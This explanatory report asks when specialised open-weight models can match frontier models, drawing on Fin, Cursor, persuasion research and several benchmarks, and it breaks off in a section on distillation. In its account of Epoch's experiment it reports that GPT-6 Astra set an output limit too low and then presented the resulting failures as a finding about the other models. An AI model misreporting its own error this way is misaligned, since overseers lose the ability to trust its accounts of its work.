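# When a specialised AI model can match a general frontier model, and what that means for vertical AI companies

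## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

A specialised AI model is one that a company has trained further for a single task or field, such as answering customers' questions or writing software. Most AI products run instead on a general model, which the product's maker rents from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The case for training a specialised model starts from a claim about how much general ability a job needs. Fergal Reid, chief AI officer of Fin, a company whose software answers customer-service queries, expects there to be "some tasks that you can saturate in terms of intelligence". On those tasks, he thinks, extra general intelligence does little. He made the remark in a podcast interview that Fin's *General intelligence isn't the bottleneck* summarises. (The company went by Intercom until 12 May 2026, according to the lender Hercules Capital, and the following month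 Salesforce agreed to buy it, as The Irish Times' *Salesforce to buy Irish-founded tech firm Fin for $3.6bn* (2026) reported.)

Reid gives the example of a clothes shop choosing between a physicist with a Nobel Prize and a retail assistant with twenty years' experience. The physicist is cleverer, but selling clothes takes only so much cleverness, and beyond that point emotional intelligence, sales experience and personality decide who does the job better. In February 2026, on the podcast Chain of Thought, he made the same point about support staff, saying that someone with an IQ of 100 or 110 will do the work about as well as someone with 140, perhaps better. The comparison leaves out the possibility that the physicist also spends twenty years in the shop. Much of the dispute depends on the fact that a general provider can train its model on specialised work too.

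Reid mostly has a narrow task in mind. Fin's software searches a business's help pages for passages relevant to a customer's question, and a language model writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For Fin's first couple of years, he saw no point in specialised models for this task. His team gave some of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models further training, tried them on live customers, and found that writing better instructions for a general model helped more. A markedly better frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its day, also seemed to arrive every quarter or two. By early 2026, he thought the models were close to having all the intelligence this task could use. Finer control over their behaviour now mattered more to him, for instance over when the software should hand a customer to a person.

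### How companies make and sell a model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number that sets its strength. Training adjusts these numbers, called parameters or weights, so that the network makes fewer errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not specialise it for any particular task. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

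Post-training comes next and takes less computing power but a lot of human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples from the field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training software rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Distillation is a shortcut in which the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It costs little, but it needs a teacher that already exists, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. The existing model that a company starts from when it does further training is called its base model.

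Some developers keep their weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its reply. Others publish the weights, and anyone may download such an open-weight model, run it and train it further, within the terms of its licence. A vertical company that wants its own model can therefore start from an open-weight one and skip the most expensive stage. The quality of that starting point depends on how far open-weight models trail models with private weights. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year.

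Inference is running a finished model to produce answers. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and providers usually charge by the million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. A company pays for a training run once but for inference every time a customer asks something. When Fin first sold its agent at $0.99 per resolved query, each resolution cost the company about $1.50 to serve.

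In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Jensen Huang (2026), the head of the chip company Nvidia, describes the AI industry as a stack of five layers. From the bottom up, they are energy, chips, infrastructure (the data centres and the systems that make thousands of processors work as one machine), models, and applications. Applications are the products people use, and Huang says economic value is created there. An application contains both a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, context, rules and checks.

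OpenAI is a horizontal company, or general provider, which trains general models and sells them for any use. Fin is a vertical company, which sells an AI product for one field. Until 2026 Fin rented the model that wrote its answers, first versions of OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0. In March 2026 it moved nearly all its English-language chat and email conversations to Apex, its own model, built on an open-weight base. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, announced the move in *The age of vertical models is here*. The move made Fin vertically integrated, since it now controls both its product and the main model inside it.

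### Small, specialised and cheap

Discussions of these models often confuse size, specialisation and price. VentureBeat called Apex 1.0 a small model, but later in the same article quoted the company as saying it has "hundreds of billions of parameters". Size is the number of parameters, and a small model has at most roughly 15 billion. Specialisation comes from training. Price depends on the chips, the serving software and the seller's margin as well as on the model.

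Cursor's models show how far apart the three can be. Cursor is a coding product that became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Its research team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model specialised entirely in coding. The team started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on code and coding tasks. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, which puts it among the largest models. It is a "mixture of experts", a network that contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so only 32 billion parameters, about 3 percent, are active at a time. The chips' memory must still hold the full trillion, but each token needs only as much arithmetic as it would in a far smaller model.

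That helps to explain Composer's low price. Cursor's *Composer* page lists the successor, Composer 2.5, which has the same base, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*, Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, ten times as much, and OpenAI charged $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4. But Cursor also sells Composer 2.5 in a faster mode at $3 and $15, six times its standard rate, so the model is not always sold at a low price. When the Cursor team writes that Composer 2 costs less to serve than frontier models, it is comparing its own costs with other companies' list prices, which may include a profit.

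Fin also has a small, specialised model that seems to be cheap. Before searching the help pages, Fin rewrites each customer's question as a clean summary. GPT-4.1 used to do this, and Reid, quoted by Bronsdon (2026) in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, vaguely recalled that it cost perhaps a quarter of a million dollars a month. His team trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family, to do the job instead, and he says this saved almost all of that money. Fin's product page gives a saving of 12.5 percent against frontier models for its issue summariser, which is hard to reconcile with his account. A small model can also be general, as is the smallest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which has 8 billion parameters.

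The distinction matters because readers can easily mistake evidence about one kind of model for evidence about another. McCabe supports his case with a prediction by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, that AI will undergo "speciation" as animal brains did, with different models for different niches. Karpathy was talking about much smaller models that keep a "cognitive core". Apex and Composer 2 are specialised, but neither is small, and a good score from a trillion-parameter coding model is little evidence of what a 14-billion-parameter model could do.

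### The argument in five links

The strategy that Reid and McCabe recommend depends on four claims besides saturation, because saturation alone does not give a vertical company a business. Each of the four could be false even if the others are true.

1. Tasks saturate. Past some level, more general ability no longer measurably improves results on the task.
2. Open-weight models have passed the intelligence threshold, the lowest general ability at which a model does the task to the standard its buyers accept.
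3. From there, training on the task adds more than further scale does.
4. The resulting advantage lasts, against the next general models and against rivals in the same field.
5. The company keeps the profit, instead of passing it to customers, suppliers or competitors.

A model can reach the threshold, where it is good enough to sell, before it reaches saturation, where more general ability would not improve it. Between those points, a better frontier model still wins business. Buyers might accept software that settles two thirds of their customers' questions and still pay extra for a model that settles 2 percent more. McCabe told VentureBeat that a difference of that size is large for a business with ten million customers.

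Better results must also still be possible at saturation, because otherwise training on the task could improve only cost and speed. The first and third links are consistent only if general ability stops helping while something else, such as judgement about when to escalate, can still improve. Reid believes this is the case in customer service. McCabe argues that the general providers are "over-serving" the field. He borrows from Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, in which an established firm improves its product beyond what many customers need and so leaves room for a simpler, cheaper one.

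On the second link, McCabe describes pre-training as a commodity of sorts and open-weight models as more than good enough for customer service. But a base that everybody can download gives no company an edge, so the fourth link has to rest on something rivals lack. For Fin, this is billions of recorded interactions between customers and agents, and tests built from them that indicate whether an answer resolved the problem. McCabe put the resulting lead over other customer-service companies at a year or more. On the fifth link, he thinks a company using the same off-the-shelf model as everyone else has no durable way to stand out, so the winners in each field must own their models.

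A computer scientist's blog post, *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion without relying on saturation. Its example is invoice coding, which means assigning each bill to the right internal account. A general model can read the vendor's name, the date and the total from the page, but the client's own vendor code and ledger account almost never appear there, and no public text contains them. A more intelligent model would still lack this information. On this version of the argument, a well-written prompt or a search of company records may supply the expert's knowledge as easily as further training. That weakens the third link, because a company whose advantage is domain expertise may not need its own model to use it. *Depth Over Breadth* also warns against narrowness, comparing a model trained only on a firm's invoices to an alien who has seen the documents and knows nothing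 of the world.

If each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. The links are not independent, though, because if a task saturates, the next frontier model cannot pull ahead on it through general ability alone, which makes the fourth link more likely.

### The opposing view

The opposing view is that general models keep improving and absorb the products built on them. A general provider spreads the cost of its research over every use, and a vertical company that rents the model gets each improvement without running a training programme. Fin itself relied on rented models for years. On the day of Apex's release, the investor Tunguz wrote in *Would you choose one software over another* that, judging by history, the gains from specialised models may be temporary because general models catch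 up, though he allowed that a chip shortage might favour more efficient specialised models.

Reid presented much of the opposing case himself on Chain of Thought. He cited the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power have tended to beat methods that rely on human expertise. Data may also offer less protection than it appears to, because its returns diminish quickly. Fin's training gets a long way with tens of millions of examples and doesn't need billions, and a provider with enough money might collect or buy tens of millions.

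General providers can also build the product. Reid's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He assumed that Anthropic had trained its model inside that harness, and reasoned that a model's maker can build a better harness for it than anyone else can. He called this "quite strategically threatening" to any company without a leading model. Cursor is in an awkward position because it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic but also depends on their models.

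The task may also change. McCabe imagines a shoe retailer's agent that advises on style and shows customers how different pairs would look on them, which requires a far more capable model than answering a question about delivery. If buyers come to expect that, the threshold rises, and a model that was good enough for the old task may fall short of the new one while the frontier models already meet it. McCabe remains "very bullish on the labs". He thinks their solution is to build cheaper specialised models too, and that they will have to acquire the tests for each task, or the companies that own them, to do so.

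## Is there a point past which a better general model stops helping with a task?

Reid's claim that a job can use only so much intelligence is easier to test as a curve. Let q stand for a model's general ability and P(q) for the share of its attempts at some task that succeed. One simple form is

P(q) = c / (1 + exp(-k(q - b)))

Here c is the task's ceiling, the success rate that models approach as their ability grows without limit. The parameter b is the ability at which a model reaches half the ceiling, so harder tasks have a higher b. The parameter k sets how steeply success rises around that point. Exam designers use curves of this kind to relate a student's ability to the chance of a right answer.

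For example, a task might have c = 0.76, k = 1 and b = 0. The units of q are arbitrary, so only the shape matters.

| General ability q | Success rate | Gain over the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0% | |
| 2 | 66.9% | 28.9 |
| 4 | 74.6% | 7.7 |
| 6 | 75.8% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 76.0% | 0.2 |

The ability a model needs depends on the success rate buyers require. If they accept software that succeeds 60 percent of the time, a model needs an ability of 1.3. If they want 70 percent, it needs 2.5. If they insist on 80 percent, no model qualifies, because the ceiling is 76 percent. For any required success rate s below the ceiling c, the threshold is b - ln(c/s - 1)/k.

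Saturation usually comes later, and it has no exact location because the curve never goes quite flat. It sets in where the remaining gain is too small to measure or to be worth its price. At Fin's original price of $0.99 per resolved query, moving from an ability of 4 to 6 would bring in a little over one cent more per conversation, so switching to a stronger model that cost two cents more per conversation would lose money. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think this is already common. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, they write that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, isn't worth its price for many tasks.

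### What sets the ceiling

Missing information is the most obvious cause. A support agent that works from a company's help pages cannot tell a customer how to return a gift if no page mentions gifts, and a larger model would lack the same information. The private ledger codes in the invoice example are also missing information.

A good answer also cannot settle every conversation, because a customer may want a refund that company policy forbids, or may close the chat before reading the reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the help pages cover 85 percent of queries, that policy permits what the customer wants in 95 percent of those, and that 94 percent of the remaining customers stay to the end. A perfect model would settle 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.94 of the conversations, or 76 percent. Filling every gap in the help pages would raise that ceiling to 89 percent. Real ceilings are less rigid,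 because a better model can sometimes get round a gap by asking the customer a question or by inferring the answer from two pages together.

When human judges disagree about which answers are acceptable, their disagreement limits how high a better general model can score. Suppose two experienced support managers mark the same replies as acceptable or not and agree on 85 percent of them. If they err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 8 percent of the time, so a perfect model would score only about 92 percent when one of them marks it. To score higher, a model would have to learn that manager's habits, which it can do by training on the manager's past decisions but not through greater general ability. A specialised model may therefore beat a frontier model on such a test without giving customers better answers.

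Sometimes scores on a test level off while models still have plenty of room to improve at the task itself. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug fixes from public code projects. Anthropic's light Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3 percent on it and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent, although the two differ more on broader tests. The fixes typically change 7 to 10 lines of code, against a median of 181 in the tasks that Cursor drew from its own engineers' sessions. The test's answers have also leaked into training data, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that frontier models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory.

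Tests quickly become too easy to tell the best models apart. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best models had gone in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty. Anyone still comparing them at that difficulty would see a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes a similar problem in AI research, where models' abilities are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

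One way to tell whether a ceiling comes from the task or the test is to give skilled people the same task with the same materials. If good support staff who may use only the help pages also settle 76 percent of conversations, the limit probably lies in the pages and the customers. If they settle 90 percent, the model still has room to improve.

### Fin's comparison of successive Claude models

The most direct commercial evidence for saturation comes from Fin. When its agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, the company tested three later Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5), and none did better at writing answers from retrieved help pages. Fin did not state how many conversations it used, what it measured or how much the models' results differed.

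Those details decide how much the result is worth. Suppose that Sonnet 4.0 sits at an ability of 4 on the curve above and one of its successors at 6, so that the true success rates are 74.6 and 75.8 percent. The usual formula for the number of conversations that each model must handle is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₂ - p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 holds the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain that is really there. The answer is about 21,000 conversations per model. With 1,000 each, the trial would miss the gain about nine times in ten, and its margin of error would be nearly four points either way. A gain of five points is much easier to find and needs only about 1,100 conversations per model.

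Fin could use fewer customer questions by replaying the same ones through both models, because then only the questions where the models get different results matter. If that happens on one question in ten, about 5,600 questions are enough. But no real customer takes part in a replay, so a person or another model has to guess whether each answer would have satisfied the customer.

Small gaps on public leaderboards are also hard to interpret. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* (unrelated to Fin's model) includes a test that gives AI agents multi-hour tasks from investment banking, law and consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5 percent and the heavier Opus 5.5 scores 73.5, each with a margin of error of nearly five points. A buyer can reasonably choose the lighter model based on these scores, but they don't establish that the task has saturated.

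Fin has enough traffic to run a trial of the necessary size, so its result may well be sound, but it could have other explanations. Instructions often work best with the model they were written for, so Opus 4.5 would have been at a disadvantage if Fin had refined its instructions for Sonnet 4.0 and not rewritten them. Anthropic may also have focused on other skills between those releases, making the newer models more capable in general but little better at the skills this task uses. The result also covers only the models Fin tried, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since.

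Fin's null result fits what the company says about Apex. Reid at first expected Apex only to be cheaper, but during training he came to believe it would also be better. If Apex really does score better, training on the task raised c in the formula after general ability had stopped helping.

### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is one of the largest academic studies of returns to scale. It measured how well language models change people's political opinions. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no such conversation. The largest model used more than 10,000 times as much compute (calculation) in pre-training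 as the smallest.

The experiments allow a comparison between scale and other ways of improving a model on the same task:

| Change | Effect on opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more pre-training compute | +1.59 |
| A hundred times more pre-training compute | +3.19 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024, which differ only in post-training | +3.50 |
| Choosing the best of 12 replies with a reward model, on open-weight models | +2.32 |
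| Fine-tuning open-weight models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.26, indistinguishable from zero |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, against a basic instruction | +2.29 |

On that scale, OpenAI's newer post-training improved GPT-4o as much as a 160-fold increase in compute would have. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.8 points, also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which the researchers believe are considerably larger.

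This is good evidence that post-training can outweigh scale, but it isn't evidence of saturation. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute stayed roughly constant over the whole range, so larger models kept getting more persuasive, but each equal gain took about ten times as much compute as the last. Among models that their developers had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable effect of scale. The estimate was +0.32 points per tenfold increase, but its interval, from -1.18 to +1.85, is too wide to rule out the overall slope.

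The reward model also complicates the study's best-known finding about small models. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg concludes that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". With the reward model, the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. But the reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-4o. At each turn the small model wrote twelve candidate replies and the large model picked the one to send, so the two models together matched GPT-4o. Fine-tuning, the method in the table that changed the small model's own weights, made no measurable difference. A company using the reward model would therefore have to pay to run the large model as well as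 the small one.

The share of accurate claims also fell, by 2.2 points, and by 12.5 points in the newer GPT-4o. The reward model worked partly by favouring replies with more factual claims. Training on a task improves whatever the trainer measures, and a customer who also cares about accuracy may value the gain less.

Persuasion probably has a ceiling that better answers cannot raise. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories that there are hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, and they doubt that many people would have a long political argument with a machine unless they were paid to do so in a survey. For their first experiment, they chose issues with moderate initial support so that opinions had room to move in either direction.

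### Everyday questions on local models

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study of ordinary chatbot queries, gives a better picture of where thresholds lie. It tested more than 20 "local" models, which are light enough to run on a good personal computer, on about a million queries. Half were prompts people had typed into ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning questions, and the remainder came from two smaller exams. On the chat prompts, a local model passed if another language model rated its reply at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. On the other sets, it had to match the known answer.

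The main result is that local models can answer 88.7 percent of such queries. This figure counts a query as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right, which assumes that each query can be sent to the best model for it. That is generous, especially on exams, because if 20 models guessed at random on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time. The researchers attribute part of the result to this selection effect.

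The best single local model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3 percent of the questions. The study counts it as local because at most 20 billion of its 120 billion parameters are active for any token, but it is not small. Small models did worse. Averaged over the four sets of questions, Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 49.6 percent with 4 billion parameters, 57.5 percent with 8 billion and 60.0 percent with 14 billion.

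Pass rates depended heavily on the kind of question. The best local model passed on 88.9 percent of chat prompts but only 64.9 percent of reasoning questions. Even with the perfect dispatcher, coverage exceeded 93 percent in creative and humanities subjects but fell to about 60 percent in technical ones such as architecture and engineering. Three frontier models together reached 82.9 percent on the reasoning questions, so greater ability still helped a lot there. The same three reached 100 percent on the chat prompts. An answer passed if it was at least as good as Qwen3-235B's, so the test could not register any improvement beyond that. A high score therefore shows that a model met the threshold, but gives little indication of whether a better reply was possible.

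Open-weight models can now reach these thresholds more easily. The best local model from 2023 answered 23.2 percent of the queries, the best from 2024 answered 48.7 percent and the best from 2025 answered 71.3 percent. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model is about as capable as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. If that lag holds in other fields, anyone can now download a base model that can do a task frontier models learned to do acceptably a year ago. However, the main results of the query study cover only single questions and answers, and a company's product often has to do more than that.

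### Where better general models still help

Freelance work shows how steep the curve can be. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 passes on 6.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8 percent. The researchers also improved the software around the newer models, so the models don't account for all of the gain. Still, scores this low are at the bottom of the curve, where each extra unit of ability multiplies the success rate (by nearly 2.7 when k = 1).

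General models also still score low on GDPx, SemiAnalysis's benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12 percent when the benchmark launched on 1 November 2026, and by 26 November Kan and colleagues had measured GPT-6.2 Astra at 19.3 percent. They also found that the sellers' safety classifiers, filters that block some requests about subjects such as hacking and biology, lowered the overall scores of both GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. In those fields, a weaker model that attempts the job may be more useful to a customer than a more able one whose filters block it.

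In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 of its staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and marked the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. A score of 100 percent would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over, but at 65 percent a manager would have sent every piece of work back.

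The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. The success curve does not easily explain this gap, because the two models score almost the same on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks and is about the closest published measure of q. General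 ability, at least as benchmarks capture it, does not determine how well a model does a particular job. This supports the case for specialised training, since something other than general ability made the difference. But Fable is a general model, so general providers can achieve this advantage too.

Neither Epoch's tasks nor SemiAnalysis's are a fair sample of work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. SemiAnalysis chose the fields where it thinks frontier models matter most. Both groups want tests that separate the best models, so they leave out the tasks where a plateau is most likely. Fin, by contrast, picked a narrow step that it had reason to think was nearly solved. Nobody has measured what share of paid work has reached a plateau.

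### Long chains of steps

A gain that looks negligible on one step can decide whether a long task succeeds. If a task has n steps, all of them must go right and errors are independent, then a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. Suppose one model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and another 99.5 percent. The difference on a single step is 1.5 points, and a buyer might well conclude that a better model no longer helps. Over 20 steps, the first model succeeds 67 percent of the time and the second 90 percent. Over 100 steps, the figures are 13 and 61 percent.

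This is one reason a model can seem good enough for chat but hopeless as an agent, which is software that carries out a job through many actions. The effect also applies to customer service, but it is smaller. Fin has three steps (rewriting, searching and answering), so at the same two accuracies it would succeed 94 or 98.5 percent of the time.

The formula overstates the problem when errors can be caught and fixed. A coding agent, for example, can run the program's tests and try again if they fail. If the weaker model noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, it would be right on 99 percent of steps and would finish 82 percent of the 20-step tasks. The advantage of a better general model therefore depends on whether mistakes are found in time to fix them, which depends partly on the harness.

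### Which tasks saturate

A better general model is most likely to stop helping with a task when the model is given everything it needs, the task takes only a few steps, and there is an answer that can't be improved much. Answering a delivery question from a help page fits this description well, so Fin's result is believable even without knowing its sample size. Much of what people ask chatbots also fits. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite a finding that 77 percent of ChatGPT queries involve practical guidance, finding information or writing.

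A clear definition helps in a different way, by making the task easier. This lowers b and lets models reach the plateau sooner, but it doesn't by itself ensure that they can reach it. Some of the mathematics and engineering questions in the local-model study have exact answers, yet strong models still do better on them than weak ones.

Performance also plateaus, sometimes at a low level, when it is limited by other people, for example by a customer's mood or a voter's stubbornness. At that point a vertical company gains little from a better model, even its own. Changing the refund policy or the help pages would help more.

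Open-ended work is the least likely to reach a point where a better model stops helping, because a research plan or a piece of software can nearly always be improved, and the reader or user can usually tell. Long tasks whose errors stay hidden until the end are just as unlikely to reach it. Larger coding projects have both features, but a small bug fix with good tests has neither, so there is no single answer for coding. The answer also varies within customer service. A better model may no longer help with a query that a help page settles, but it probably still helps with a dispute that needs a refund, a changed booking and a message to the courier, and customers may come to expect more from how such disputes are handled.

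## How is an open-weight or small model trained to match a frontier model on one task?

A vertical company that starts from an open-weight model trains it further in stages, each teaching something different. Cursor has published an unusually detailed account of this process for two coding models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Cursor had tens of thousands of chips, which few vertical companies could match. A company that needs only a small model, such as Fin's query rewriter, for a narrow job can skip most of the stages.

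### Choosing a base

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes three tests that Cursor gave to the three open-weight models it considered, all from Chinese developers. The first was a quiz on programming knowledge, built from cases where an earlier Composer had to look something up. The second asked the model to reconstruct a file after many edits and counted the characters it got wrong. The third measured how well the model predicted Cursor's private code, which had not leaked into anyone's training data. This third score is the sum of -log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

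| Model | Knowledge quiz (higher is better) | File-tracking error (lower is better) | Prediction error on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 beat Kimi K2.5 on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi, citing its generally strong results and how efficiently it ran on Cursor's systems. Cursor did not say how much efficiency counted in the decision. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, said Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). GPT-5.4, a frontier model, scored 92.5 percent on the quiz, nine points more than the highest-scoring base model.

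The team ignored each base model's performance as a coding agent because it had found that later reinforcement learning drastically changes those skills. A company that picks the base model with the best score on its target task may be choosing it for earlier post-training that the company's own post-training will overwrite.

### Gathering the data

Continued pre-training needs plain text from the field, fine-tuning needs worked examples, and reinforcement learning needs tasks that the model can attempt and a way to check the result. The tasks are the hardest to get. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, splits each one into a harness, a simulated computer for the model to work on, and a reward that checks the work at the end. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he says that coding companies are lucky because GitHub holds a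 huge number of public projects, and a model can install whatever each one needs to run.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a codebase with many tests, leaving the rest working. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests show whether the new version works. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, lists the data for further pre-training and fine-tuning among the details Cursor has not disclosed, so outsiders could not repeat the training exactly.

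Test material can slip into the training data and make a model look better than it is. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data for this later model accidentally included an old snapshot of Cursor's own codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, the company's private test.

### Continued pre-training

In this stage, the model reads text from the field and learns to predict each next token, as it did in its original pre-training. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

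L = -(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t-1))

where T is the number of tokens and x_t is the token at position t. A token that the model thought 50 percent likely adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it thought 90 percent likely adds 0.11. Cassano says the model picks up software libraries and common code patterns this way.

Cursor did this in three phases. It spent most of the computing power on passages of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, because coding sessions can be very long. It finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks.

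To check that continued pre-training was worthwhile, the team tested it on a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They gave copies of the model a small, medium or large amount of continued pre-training, then the same brief fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted Cursor's code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better base knowledge translates "reliably" into a better agent, but "reliably" is a strong word for one experiment on one smaller model. The team also compared rewards after a fixed number of steps, so copies with less pre-training might have caught up with more reinforcement learning.

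Continued pre-training does not teach a model to prefer good work. Cassano says it teaches the model to write code but not to tell correct code from incorrect code, because both are just text to predict. Heavy training on one field can also weaken skills that the field's text does not require.

### Worked examples, and how many a task needs

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a smaller set of chosen questions and answers. The main cost is usually paying people to write or label examples, so a company would like to know in advance how many examples it needs.

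Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine, finance and customer enquiries, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. On some tasks, accuracy jumped with the first 50 examples, while on others it barely changed until the model had seen a certain number and then rose sharply. Accuracy tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. How well the model did before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how many examples it would need.

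Je and Raffel also found a way to predict how many labelled examples a task needs, using just 32 chosen from the 10 percent of cases where the model is least confident. They calculate each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights, and measure how closely the gradients agree. If they agree, learning from one example helps with the others, so a small set may be enough. If they conflict, the task probably needs more.

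This agreement score predicts the average height of the task's learning curve, A, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that the model learns almost everything from a few examples. The curve itself is approximately

f(x) = x^p, where p = (1 - A)/A

f is the share of the possible improvement that the model has achieved, and x is the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, where 5,000 examples is 1. If A is 0.5, then p is 1, and reaching 80 percent of the improvement takes 5,000^0.8, or about 910 examples. The predictions of A were off by 0.086 on average. If A were that much higher or lower, the answer would be about 500 or 1,440 examples. A company can therefore use the method to estimate whether it needs hundreds of examples or thousands, but not to set an exact budget.

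Even a rough prediction of how many examples a task needs saves labelling and training. To reach 80 percent of the improvement on an average task, a company that labelled 5,000 examples at the start would label about 3,200 too many, and one that added examples step by step would need four extra training runs. With the prediction, a company would label about 750 too many and need one extra run.

Most of the 30 tasks were classification or question answering, where an answer is either right or wrong. The method did worse on two broad exams, one covering 57 subjects and the other medical entrance questions, where the model stayed below about 75 percent of human level even after 10,000 examples. Je and Raffel measured success against human-level accuracy, or the best accuracy they observed if that was higher, so an 8-billion-parameter model could reach its plateau and still trail a frontier model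 on the same task.

### Distillation

A teacher model can write the worked examples instead of people. If the company has only the teacher's text, it fine-tunes the student model on that text in the ordinary way. If it also has the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, it can train the student to match the whole distribution:

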